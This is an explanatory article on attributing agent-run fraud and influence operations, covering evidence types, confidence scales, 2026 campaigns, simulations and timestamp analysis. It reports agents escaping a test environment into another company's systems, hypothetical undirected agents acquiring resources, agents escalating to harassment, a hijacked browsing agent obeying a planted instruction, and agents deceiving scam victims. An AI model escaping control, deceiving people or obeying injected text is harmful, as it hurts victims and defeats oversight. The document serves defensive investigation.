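# Attributing fraud and influence operations when no human operators are involved

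## What attributing an operation means

Attribution means finding out who ran, ordered or is responsible for an operation, and stating how certain the answer is. Many of its methods come from investigating network intrusions, but investigators also apply them to influence operations and fraud. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. For example, a contractor in one country might run a few hundred social media accounts that pose as voters in another. A fraud operation can use much the same equipment to take money, as when accounts court lonely people for some weeks and then recommend an investment. Both depend on persona accounts, which present a person who does not exist.

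Until recently, fraud and influence operations needed hands-on operators, the people who run accounts or talk to victims day to day. Investigators found these operators through the traces they left while writing posts and answering messages. AI agents can now do much of that work. An agent is a language model joined to tools and a control loop, so that it can carry out many steps without instructions for each. This complicates attribution because investigators usually find whoever pays for an operation by starting with the people who do its daily work.

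### Four claims of rising difficulty

Attributing an operation can mean making any of at least four claims. The grouping claim is that certain accounts belong together. The organisation claim is that a particular company, agency or gang ran them. The sponsor claim is that somebody, perhaps outside that organisation, ordered or paid for the work. The liability claim is that a named person is legally responsible for it, in court or under sanctions.

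Evidence for one of these rarely establishes the next. If twenty accounts promote the same fake trading site from the same server, that is a good reason to group them, but it doesn't show who rents the server. A payroll might show that a firm employed the people behind the accounts, but not whether the firm acted for itself or for a client. Even if investigators find a contract with the client, a prosecutor still has to prove which director signed it and what he knew.

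In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divided the attribution of network intrusions into similar levels. The tactical level concerns how an attack worked, the operational level its overall architecture and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level who is responsible and why. They argued that attribution is a matter of degree, though cases are often treated as either solved or unsolvable, and that uncertainty tends to grow from technical to political questions. Forensic traces can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to form hypotheses about motive, which the traces may only partly support. Rid and Buchanan also warned that more technical detail does not necessarily make the strategic answer more certain. This matters for operations run by agents, which may leave investigators with a lot of software to examine and very little evidence about people.

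For influence operations the closest equivalent is in Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a joint report from a NATO-accredited centre and a Ukrainian government one. They distinguish four grades of precision:

- actors based in a given country;
- individuals associated with a given organisation;
- an organisation that is associated with a country or acts on its behalf;
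- named individuals who work for that organisation on the country's behalf.

This scheme fits fraud poorly because it assumes that a state is behind the operation. In a scam ring, the organisation and the sponsor are often the same people, and the motive is seldom in doubt. The hard part tends to be tracing the ring to a person whom a court can reach.

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, was easier to identify than its sponsor. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, note that the Russian state did not own it. Its alleged owner was Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman reportedly close to President Putin, and it probably acted on the government's behalf or instructions. Investigators were therefore much less sure of the sponsor than of the organisation, and they resorted to phrases that implied a connection without asserting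 one. Pamment and Smith object to undefined expressions such as "Kremlin-backed" because a reader cannot tell whether they mean a payment, an order or a shared opinion.

One remedy is a vocabulary for degrees of sponsorship. Smith and colleagues borrow a ten-stage scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey devised for cyber attacks. In a state-encouraged operation, third parties are in control and the government encourages them as a matter of policy, for instance when officials repeat the operation's stories. In a state-shaped operation, the government also provides some support and informal coordination. In a state-coordinated operation, it coordinates the third parties and gives them technical or tactical help, often covertly. In a state-ordered operation, it uses them as proxies under its direct command. The evidence for these last two stages is nearly the same except for proof of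 command, which outsiders seldom see.

How far an investigator needs to trace an operation depends on who is asking, as Lin (2016) pointed out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. A platform can remove accounts based only on the claim that they belong together, while a foreign ministry weighing sanctions needs to know the organisation responsible and preferably its sponsor. Lin adds that naming the party ultimately responsible is to a large degree a legal and political question as well as a factual one.

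### Kinds of evidence, and who holds them

Pamment and Smith sort the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of the digital and financial traces an operation leaves, such as internet addresses, domain registrations and transaction records. Behavioural evidence includes when the accounts post, whom they amplify and which tricks they reuse. Contextual evidence includes the stories an operation spreads, the events it follows and who would benefit. It requires the most interpretation and is the easiest to fake, since an operation can be made to look like a rival's work. The scheme also includes a legal and ethical assessment of whether to publish a finding and how to word it. The Psychological Defence Research Institute, where Pamment works, reports in *Attribution framework used by Microsoft* that Microsoft's threat analysis centre used the scheme to attribute an operation against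 the French magazine Charlie Hebdo.

No single party holds all of this.

| Holder | What it typically has | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Login addresses, registration data, private groups and messages | Activity on other platforms |
| Banks and payment firms | Names on accounts, transfers and their dates | The posts and conversations |
| Model vendors | Calls to a model and the replies, filed under a customer account | What the agent did with the replies |
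| Police | Power to seize devices and demand records | Reach into uncooperative countries |
| Intelligence services | Intercepted communications, human sources | Freedom to publish how they know |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, domain records, leaked files | Nearly everything above |

The 2022 framework does not include model vendors among the data holders, but they now belong there. These companies host a model and record which customer account made each call to it.

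Because access is uneven, most public attributions originate with someone other than the researchers reporting them, which readers can easily miss. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations. The researchers made their own attribution in 19, cited somebody else's in 26, and added evidence to another party's in ten. The attributions they relied on usually came from a platform that had announced its conclusion but withheld the technical data behind it. The research firm Graphika, for instance, stated in one report that it could not independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. Three reports that name the same culprit may therefore rest on the same evidence, which one company holds and has not shared.

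Smith and colleagues rate financial records among the clearest links to whoever controls an operation, because money is harder to disguise than content. They also rate them the hardest to obtain, because private firms or the police hold most of them. Fraud investigators have some advantage here. A scam has to collect money from its victims, so at least one payment trail starts with a victim who is willing to share the records.

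In operations that people run, five traces have done most of the work:

- Wages lead from the people who do the daily work to whoever employs them.
- Operators make mistakes, such as logging in once without hiding their location or registering a persona account with their own telephone number.
- Shared infrastructure, meaning servers, domains and tracking codes, ties together accounts and websites that claim to have nothing to do with one another.
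- Language habits, from errors carried over from a mother tongue to favourite turns of phrase, narrow down who wrote the text.
- Working hours suggest a time zone, and breaks for weekends and public holidays can suggest a country.

### Stating confidence

Since none of this yields certainty, investigators attach a confidence level to their claims. Smith and colleagues compare several scales. On the scale in the framework's current version, a score of 0–19 out of 100 means very low confidence, 20–39 low, 40–59 moderate, 60–79 high and 80–100 very high. The British government's yardstick instead assigns percentages to words, so "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. Defining the scale in the report matters more than which scale the investigator picks, because people interpret "probable" very differently.

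A confidence level applies to a single claim. Pamment and Smith give the example of a journalist who joins a closed group that mixes vaccine disinformation with ordinary health advice, and finds that several of its accounts lead to a web domain owned by a public relations company. The domain record deserves high confidence, but the journalist's interpretation of the accounts' behavior and intent deserves only medium confidence. Rating the whole attribution "high" would hide this difference, and would hide even more uncertainty if the claim were that a client of the company had ordered the campaign.

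Smith and colleagues also work through a real campaign from the second half of 2023 that portrayed Ukraine as hopelessly corrupt. Analysts identified 86 clusters in more than 130,000 messages, each pushing a common theme. The sources spreading corruption stories included 462 with direct Russian affiliations and 223 bot accounts. The analysts rated the technical evidence moderate to high and the other two kinds high. They concluded with high confidence (80% or more) that the campaign was somewhere between state-shaped and state-coordinated, but stated that they had no payment records or contracts.

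That candour is worth copying, but the number looks too high. The analysts had classed clusters as pro-Kremlin partly because the stories matched Russian state messaging, then used the same match as contextual evidence of Russian involvement, and it cannot count fully both times. A smaller problem is that the framework's own scale defines 80% and above as "very high", so two careful readers could interpret the claim differently. Smith and colleagues' general rule is sounder than this application of it. A robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two kinds of evidence, a list of what is missing, and a stated range of confidence.

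Governments often give less than that. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* reports that states only sometimes mention evidence in their public statements about cyber operations, and give a level of confidence in only a few instances.

### The parts of an agent-run operation

In a romance scam run by an AI agent, a victim writes to a persona account on a messaging service. A program called the harness combines the message with its standing instructions and any notes it has stored about the victim, then sends everything to a language model. The model returns a reply and may also request a tool, such as one that generates a photograph or schedules a message for later. The harness runs any requested tool, posts the reply, updates its notes and waits for the next message. This cycle can run for hundreds of victims at once without a person having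 to read any of the conversations.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions, memory and scheduling. It runs on a server that somebody rents or owns. The model may run there too if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and use it on their own machines without leaving a log at a vendor. Otherwise the harness calls a vendor's model over the internet, using an account that somebody opened. The operation also needs persona accounts and, in a fraud, somewhere for the money to go.

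The deployer is the person or organisation that set up the agent and gave it its goal. The deployer may differ from the sponsor, as when a political party hires a marketing firm and the firm configures the agents. The agents replace the employees who would once have run the accounts for the firm. Investigators could identify those employees, sometimes question them, and follow their pay.

Each part of an operation still leaves evidence, but usually with different parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how victims observe the harm while the vendor holds the account behind it, and neither can connect the two alone. The paper's proposal covers only models that a vendor or hosting service runs. The more of the operation a deployer keeps on private machines, the less evidence outsiders can find. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues,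 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, reaches the same conclusion.

Evidence that a set of accounts used a popular model is class evidence, because it fits everyone who uses that model. A payment from a named bank account to the company that rents out the server is individual evidence, because it singles out one suspect. Agents may well increase the share of class evidence, since unrelated deployers can pick the same off-the-shelf model and harness.

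### Three meanings of "no human operator"

The phrase "no human operator" can describe three quite different situations, and they do not leave the investigator with the same claims to prove.

In a hands-off operation, a deployer who wants the fraud or propaganda sets a goal and steps back, so only the hands-on operators are missing. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, a New York Times report from September 2026, describes influence operations of this kind, in which agents opened and ran networks of fake accounts with minimal human involvement, though it relies largely on unnamed officials and researchers. For fraud, Chocron and colleagues point to voice-agent services that join hosted models to telephone lines, in effect a ready-made kit for automated scam calls. All four claims could still be proved in such cases, because there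 was an organisation, there may have been a sponsor, and people made decisions for which they can be liable.

In cases of unrequested harm, a deployer's agent does something the deployer never asked for. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent told to stop customers from cancelling a service. It finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. The organisation claim still holds, but there is no sponsor to find because nobody ordered the harassment. Liability then depends on whether the deployer was careless. They also include hijacked agents in this group, such as a browsing agent that obeys a malicious instruction planted on a web page. In that case someone other than the deployer intended the harm, so an investigator who stops at the deployer's account will name the wrong party. An investigator can just as easily clear a deployer who did order the harm, since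 that deployer has every reason to call it an accident.

The remaining possibility is an undirected agent, which no person currently directs. Bollinger and colleagues model an agent that escapes its original environment and acquires resources for itself. In June 2026 they judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this would require, although the gap was narrowing fast, and they knew of no confirmed incident of lost control. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This came closer to the undirected case than any earlier incident, but the agents were part of an evaluation that OpenAI was running, so the episode fits better under unrequested harm. Undirected agents are still mainly a future possibility in fraud and influence operations.

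An agent might end up running without a human operator even if it never escaped. Its deployer could be arrested, die, or forget about a server paid for a year in advance, and the agent would keep writing to victims until the credit ran out. An investigator could still show that the agent's accounts belonged together. Attributing the operation to an organisation, however, would depend on past facts, such as who had set up the agent and who last paid for the machine it ran on.

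## Working out what people did and what agents did

Even when agents run an operation from day to day, somebody usually has to start it, supply it and collect from it. An investigator's first task is to list the contact points, the moments when a person gave the operation an instruction, an account or money, or took something out of it. Only these moments can leave traces of a person. Suppose a man writes the instructions for a romance scam in March, buys two hundred messaging accounts in April and withdraws the takings every other Friday, while agents write fifty thousand messages to the victims. An investigator who reads every message will learn very little about the man, but one of his purchases or withdrawals might be enough to find him.

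An investigator lists each task in the operation and records who decided on it, who carried it out and who paid for it. These can be different parties, and a label like "AI-run" hides the difference. The list should also give the source for each answer, because much of the public information about agent-run operations comes from unnamed officials or from a company with a reputation to protect.

### The campaigns of 2026

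The New York Times report of September 2026 covered an Iranian campaign, a Chinese one and two by private companies in Israel. In The Indian Express's copy, officials and security researchers say the deployers used Chinese open-weight models, switched off the safeguards in most cases, and let hundreds of agents open accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. A longer copy, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that this was one of the first times agents had handled every stage of a campaign, and that the results were crude.

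American intelligence agencies, technology companies and outside security experts concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns were "state-backed", the kind of undefined phrase that Pamment and Smith object to. The published accounts include no payment, document or server record that would let anyone else check this conclusion. They give almost no detail about the Chinese campaign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported only that, according to American officials, China had tested the same methods.

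The Iranian campaign is better documented because Meta had described what appears to be the same network three weeks earlier. In its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta reported removing four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, which fits the New York Times' figure of nearly 80,000. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* also treats the two as one campaign.

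Descriptions of the Iran-linked operation differ on who did the work. Officials told the New York Times that agents had opened and run the accounts. Meta refers throughout to "operators", who hid behind American and Canadian internet addresses, and says only that AI generated some of the content. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) adds that the operators messaged political figures and news outlets directly to propose collaborations, without success. A few employees could run 35 accounts by hand, so the number of accounts doesn't show that agents ran them.

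Both descriptions might be accurate. Meta sees only its own platforms, and intelligence agencies may have seen the software behind the accounts. But nobody has published evidence that would settle the question, so an investigator who assumed that agents did it could stop looking for staff who exist. The sponsor is uncertain too. Meta reports links to "actors in Iran" and does not mention the Iranian state, so the public case for state sponsorship rests on the unnamed officials' claims.

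One of the two Israeli campaigns seems to be a network that Meta describes in the same report without naming a company. It had 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and targeted audiences in eight countries, including France, Britain, Togo and Angola. People set up main accounts posing as local news outlets, religious groups and activists, and clusters of automated accounts boosted them with AI-written comments. The operators called this "Mother-Child". Meta assesses that they worked for hire, probably for several clients, and says they automated the comments through one AI platform's API.

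That last detail is useful to an investigator because it means a vendor may have logs. Logs may exist even if a campaign reportedly used a Chinese open-weight model, since anyone can also rent such a model from a hosting service.

The New York Times quoted Meta as saying that AI now sits inside systems that need "minimal human intervention", but Meta's sentence continues "per unit of output". The full phrase describes a ratio, which an office of twenty people overseeing a million comments would satisfy. Investigators could still find those people, their office and their wages.

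### IntelEye's account of itself

IntelEye, the other Israeli company, has described its operation in public. Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the Tel Aviv firm in 2023. One of its co-founders, Maor Sellek, told the New York Times that it had used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. By his account, as reported by the Israeli news site ynet, the firm bought about 10,000 social media accounts and agents ran about 1,000 of them. He said the model chose the topics and texts without direct human involvement. Some of the accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israel's October election and others opposed him. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sellek also said the agents' comments had not been very successful at raising engagement.

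Sellek called all of this defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, though he conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms. A Meta spokesperson said the activity looked like a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and that Meta's automated systems had removed most of them. Whether the purpose was defensive is a question of judgement, but the answer doesn't change the contact points.

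The accounts are the most promising of these, but there are conflicting stories about where they came from. An American security official said that IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts, whereas Sellek says that the firm bought them. If an agent registered an account, investigators can start with the email address or telephone number it used. If the firm bought the account, a seller took payment and may have kept the messages. An order for 10,000 accounts also needs a budget and probably somebody's approval. Both stories could be partly true, for instance if agents filled in new profiles on old accounts that the firm had bought.

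Sellek said only that about 1,000 of the accounts were operational, so it isn't clear what happened to the other 9,000. If the platforms had already disabled the rest, their records might show who made those accounts before IntelEye acquired them.

Nobody outside the firm has confirmed the claim that the model chose the topics. Posts for and against Netanyahu are as consistent with an instruction to provoke both sides as with a model choosing its own topics. It's also hard to see how a thousand accounts would have converged on one country's election without some direction. Perhaps a person set the general subject and the model picked topics within it. The agents' standing instructions would show whether this happened, and IntelEye presumably has them.

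### What agents did in simulations

In a simulation the researchers supply everything, so it is possible to see exactly what people still had to do. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulated social network with 10,000 "civilians", who stood in for ordinary users, and 1,000 AI operators. An AI manager gave the operators private guidance. The campaign passed through ten phases:

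1. reconnaissance
2. narrative design
3. infrastructure
4. content production
5. laundering, in which operators relay material through other sources
6. integration into wider conversations
7. amplification
8. absorption by the audience
9. adaptation
10. evaluation

At each step, the software gave an operator a limited view of the platform. One call to the model selected an action from a permitted list. If the action needed text, a second call wrote it. The main runs used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model.

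One campaign was meant to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another was meant to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a baseline that had the same civilians but no operators. They measured the "directional lift", the change in the civilians' average belief during the campaign minus the change in the baseline, with the sign set so that a positive number means success. On a scale from 0 to 10, the lift was 0.130 for Russia, 0.132 for insects and 0.336 for distrust of institutions.

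These numbers are weak evidence about persuading real people, as Olejnik and colleagues stress. When a simulated civilian encountered a post, a language model rated it. A fixed rule then multiplied seven numbers, including the post's rated persuasiveness and the civilian's trust in its source, and added the result to the civilian's belief. The simulation was therefore designed so that persuasive posts would change minds. It does show that one open-weight model can fill every role in a long campaign and keep it going.

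Olejnik reports in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that other open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, also worked. Before each run, the researchers specified what to influence, in which direction and within what limits, and the agents then chose the individual actions. The researchers had also written the sequence of phases, and the simulator supplied the accounts. No agent had to get past a registration check, rent a server or pay for anything, which are the tasks most likely to lead an investigator to a person.

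*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Southern California and two other universities, describes a smaller simulation that tested whether agents need anyone to coordinate them. The researchers put ten influence agents among 40 ordinary ones and prompted the ten to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. In one version the influence agents knew nothing more. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five steps to propose and adopt strategies. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 steps each time.

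| Measure | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Collective strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the agents' re-shares that went to one another | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Density of the network among them | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of their posts (ordinary agents: 0.61–0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Listing teammates' names in the prompt had nearly as much effect on most of these measures as holding regular meetings. When accounts in a troll farm promote one another in concert, this suggests that a supervisor is giving orders, and an investigator can look for that person. Among agents, the same pattern may come from a few lines that somebody wrote once. It still supports the claim that the accounts belong together, but less securely than it might seem. Agents in the first version re-shared one another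 heavily without knowing they had teammates, so two deployers who gave their agents the same goal and hashtag might look like one. Three runs per version, with 50 agents in each, are too few to establish this, but the possibility is worth checking.

### Scams: the conversation and the money

The best evidence on which parts of fraud agents can take over concerns the conversation with the victim. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams. They also ran a week-long blinded comparison between a language-model agent and human operators. Participants trusted the agent more (p = 0.007) and did what it asked 46% of the time, a higher rate than for the human operators. Popular safety filters caught none of the scam dialogues.

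So agents can probably do the work of hands-on operators in such a scam. But a week is shorter than many real courtships, and researchers can't ask participants for their savings. No well-documented case has yet emerged in which agents ran a scam from the first message to the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users, but Anthropic presents it as misuse by human threat actors, so it does not appear to be a scam that agents ran.

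The trade between scam groups suggests where people will still be involved. According to Meta, scam operations increasingly resemble supply chains, in which one group creates accounts and another deploys them, or one registers web domains and another builds an audience on them. Meta sees each handoff as a chance for defenders to intervene. For attribution, each handoff is a point of contact between groups, and it remains even if an agent replaces the person in the chat, because the ring still has to pay its supplier. Agents may be able to move cryptocurrency between wallets, but there is presumably still a person who wants to spend it.

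Automation could also leave investigators with fewer witnesses. Meta describes compounds in Southeast Asia where syndicates force trafficked people to carry out scams under threat of violence. Those who get out can describe the buildings and the bosses. If a syndicate replaces forced workers with agents, it holds fewer people captive, which is plainly good, but investigators have fewer of these accounts to draw on.

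### Could a person have ordered this post?

Deciding who did what is hardest for a single post. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that an outsider can't tell whether an agent made a post unprompted or a person privately ordered it. They give each post a hidden label *z*, which is 0 if the agent acted on its own and 1 if a person directed it. An outsider sees only the post's text, time, community, votes and replies. If an agent made a post unprompted, its deployer could instead have told it to write about that topic, in that style, at about that time. The result would have looked the same, so the observations cannot determine *z*.

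Real instructions range from "be helpful" to word-for-word dictation. Zerhoudi and colleagues reply that if outsiders cannot tell even the two extremes apart, they cannot make finer distinctions either.

They call the claim a conjecture. The argument shows that a private order could have produced any given post, but not that an order is as likely as the alternative. An investigator who knows how deployers usually work might reasonably assume that nobody dictates the four-hundredth reply to a stranger about the weather, but that assumption comes from background knowledge, not from the post itself.

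If an agent comments on an unforeseeable event four seconds after it happens, the agent more likely acted on its own, because no person had time to read the news and type an instruction. A slow reply doesn't settle whether a person was involved, because the agent might simply have been slow. A fast reply rules out dictation of that post, but the deployer may still have wanted exactly that kind of post. For example, a deployer can tell an agent in advance to attack a certain minister whenever she is in the news, and the agent will do so within seconds.

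Zerhoudi and colleagues are more optimistic about populations. Their data cover 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents during the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of *n* independent measurements between 0 and 1 misses the true average by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). With 18,750 agents, the chance of an error above one percentage point is under 5%. Researchers can therefore compare large groups precisely even if they can't classify any one member.

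They scored the agents on five signals, including a verified email address and a proven link to an owner's outside account, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The low-scoring agents were much more often "one-shot" (0.52 against 0.18) and took part in a narrower range of communities. This is of limited help to an investigator because nobody knows which agents in either group were following orders. The inequality also assumes independent measurements, and two hundred persona accounts under one deployer are closer to one measurement than two hundred. Some of the posters may also have been people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people can post through Moltbook's programming interface and that other investigators found a lot of human-written material there.

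Other researchers have tried to identify agents that people controlled directly. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) flags 942 Moltbook agents, or 8.8% of its sample, whose posting patterns looked more like a person's than a scheduler's, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) sorts agents by how regularly they post. These methods can suggest that a person was controlling an agent, but they can't reveal what instructions an agent was following if it posted at perfectly regular times.

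The conjecture assumes that the analyst cannot see how the deployer configured the agent, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge, but investigators sometimes can. *When Agents Talk* describes the text files in which people set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An investigator who has such a file can compare the agent's posts with its instructions. Vendor logs, an exposed control panel or messages between a deployer and a client could serve the same purpose.

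Often a person will have partly directed what an agent posted. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers asked agents how their humans influenced their posts. One replied that it had received "a direction and a lens, not a script", and decided for itself what to post and when. An agent's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the arrangement is plausible. In such a case, the investigator should record what the person specified and what they left open, rather than label the post as simply ordered or unprompted.

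How much it matters whether a person or an agent acted depends on the claim. Every agent profile in the Moltbook data included information about an owner, so an investigator could often name the account behind an agent without knowing whether anyone had ordered a particular post. The grouping and organisation claims don't require *z*. A sponsor claim requires evidence of an order or a payment, and posts rarely contained that evidence even when people wrote them. The conjecture matters most for liability, when a deployer insists that the agent acted by itself. Posts alone can't refute that. If the deployer ran everything on a private machine, wiped it afterwards, and never discussed the plan with anyone, there may be no other evidence to refute it.

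### Who did what

The table lists who did each task in the cases above. It omits the Chinese campaign because officials have disclosed too little to fill a column.

| Task | Iranian network | IntelEye | Israeli for-hire network | The two simulations | Romance-scam study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | People; officials say with state backing | People set up the project; the model chose topics, according to the firm | People, probably for several clients | Researchers | Researchers |
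| Getting accounts | Agents, according to officials; Meta mentions only operators | The firm bought them, according to Sellek; agents created them, according to an official | Not public | The simulator supplied them | Not tested |
| Writing | AI, at least in part | The model | AI wrote the comments; people ran the main brands | Agents | An agent or a person, for comparison |
| Replying | Agents or operators; accounts differ | Agents | Automated accounts | Agents | An agent or a person, for comparison |
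| Paying | Not public | The firm, at least for the accounts | Operators spent about $100 on advertising; other costs not public | Researchers | Researchers |
| Cashing out | No victims' money to collect | No victims' money to collect | Client fees, if Meta is right about the clients | None | Not tested |

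## Reading the timing of activity

Posts, logins, payments and changes to an agent's instructions usually carry timestamps. Investigators have long used them to estimate where the people behind an operation live and whether they work for a wage. When agents write the posts, most of the timestamps reflect a scheduler, the part of the harness that decides when an agent runs. Timestamps from the contact points, where a person is still involved, follow that person's daily routine, so an investigator has to separate the two kinds before counting them.

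### Working hours in operations that people run

The investigator converts every timestamp to one standard clock, counts activity by hour and weekday, and looks for a daily quiet stretch long enough for sleep. That stretch narrows down the time zone. A dip around noon and quiet weekends suggest a job rather than a hobby, since volunteers tend to post in the evenings and on days off. Holidays can help distinguish countries that share a time zone. China and Singapore keep the same time, but the Chinese government turns certain weekend days into working days to make up for long public holidays. A network that is busy on those days is more likely to be in China than in Singapore.

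The clearest published case is Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese influence operation from which Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts in 2023. According to The Record's *Chinese law enforcement linked to largest covert influence operation ever discovered*, Meta found that each cluster of accounts was active in regular shifts on Beijing time. Posting peaked mid-morning, soon after lunch and in the evening, and dropped at mealtimes. Table.Media's *Meta investigates 'Spamouflage' on Facebook* (2023) adds that the lunchtime dip occurred from Monday to Friday. The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted 'largest known cross-platform' China-linked disinformation campaign* quotes Meta's inference that the members of each cluster "may have worked from a shared location, such as an office". The hours couldn't show where in China any such office was, because the whole country officially uses Beijing time.

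An American criminal complaint of April 2023 describes such a workplace, China's "912 Special Project Working Group." The U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* alleges that the officers worked from a police facility in Beijing and created thousands of fake personas. Headquarters set the topics, and the group rewarded officers who ran several personas without detection. The filing also includes alleged staff rosters, according to Vumetric's *US alleges China created troll army that tried to have dissidents booted* (2023). Several of the group's Facebook accounts shared an internet address belonging to a Texas provider. A proxy can supply a Texas address, but it doesn't change when its user posts, and 2 p.m. in Beijing is 1 a.m. in most of Texas in summer.

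Ben Nimmo, Meta's head of threat intelligence at the time, told reporters that the group's social media activity was part of Spamouflage. The shifts Meta inferred from timestamps therefore fit a workplace prosecutors described from other evidence. This is only a partial check on the method, because the charges are unproven and the research firm Graphika had low confidence in the connections it could see from public sources.

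The 912 case also shows how an investigator could misread the hours of activity. According to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2023), the officers allegedly monitored one critic's accounts every day, including weekends and holidays, and their office had beds for round-the-clock work. An investigator who expected quiet weekends might have ruled out salaried staff. The report also describes "taskings", or orders to post on a subject. In May 2022, the team was ordered to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to criticise American policing, and numerous posts followed. An investigator who obtains dated orders can check whether bursts of posts follow them. Such bursts are better evidence of direction than the hour of day.

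A model vendor can see a different set of timestamps, those of the prompts its users send. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts and messages for sham news and consulting firms supposedly based in Europe or Turkey. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Nine to six in Beijing is 4 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Turkey, which doesn't match a normal Turkish working day. But OpenAI gives no hourly counts, so readers can't tell how much of the activity fell within those hours, and the hours and language alone would also fit Chinese speakers in Taiwan or Singapore. If a scheduled agent had sent the prompts, OpenAI's log would have shown the times it was scheduled to run, not the hours its operators worked.

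Nobody seems to have published an hour-by-hour analysis of activity at a scam compound. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a slower pattern, in which the activity of Southeast Asian scam syndicates moves from place to place after real-world events and under pressure from law enforcement. This pattern could help link a drop in scam messages to a police raid, but it doesn't show what hours the scammers work.

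Hours are also harder to interpret in a romance scam, because the staff have to answer when the victim is awake. When it is 8 p.m. in New York, it is 7 or 8 a.m. the next day in Cambodia. The timing of replies therefore partly reflects the victim's schedule. The timing of first messages to new targets and changes to payment accounts is more useful, since the ring chooses when to make them. Withdrawals can also help if the timestamp records when someone requested the money rather than when the bank processed the request.

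### An invented example

Suppose investigators have 1,000 posts from a troll farm, and 800 of them fall between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in one time zone. If each post were equally likely to appear at any time of day, independently of the others, that nine-hour window would contain 375 posts on average. The standard deviation would be √(*np*(1−*p*)), or about 15, where *n* is the number of posts and *p* is the probability that a post falls in the window.

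The investigators also have 1,000 posts from an agent network, 380 of which fall in the same window. This is not evidence of anyone's working hours. But they also recovered the times of 40 changes to the agents' instructions, and 34 of those fall in the window.

| Activity | Total | In the window | Even spread predicts | Standard deviation | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll farm's posts | 1,000 | 800 | 375 | about 15 | 28 standard deviations |
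| Agents' posts | 1,000 | 380 | 375 | about 15 | 0.3 |
| Changes to the agents' instructions | 40 | 34 | 15 | about 3 | 6 |

If the 40 changes were independent and equally likely at any time, 34 or more would fall in the window about once in a billion times. They almost certainly weren't independent, because somebody adjusting an agent tends to make several changes in a row. If the 40 changes came from eight sittings, seven of them in the window, the investigators have only eight observations, and chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about once in 180 times. Posts aren't independent either, since one news event can set off a hundred of them.

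The investigators may also have picked the window after seeing the data. A nine-hour window can start at any of 24 hours, and one of those windows may look busy by chance. A cautious correction is to multiply the probability by 24. One in a billion is still tiny after this correction, but one in 180 becomes about 13%, which is far too high to support an accusation. It is better to fix the window in advance, or to choose it from one month's data and test it on the next. More data also helps. If fourteen of sixteen sittings fall in the window, the corrected probability is only about 0.1%.

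Timestamps that fit a workday better than an even spread are also weak evidence of location, because almost anyone who sleeps at regular hours will produce an uneven pattern. Nine to six in Beijing is also nine to six in Manila and, in summer, 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in New York. The timestamps in the example might therefore belong to an office worker in either Beijing or Manila, or to an American who works at night. Investigators have to compare these possibilities with one another, and lunch breaks and holidays help more with that than the window itself.

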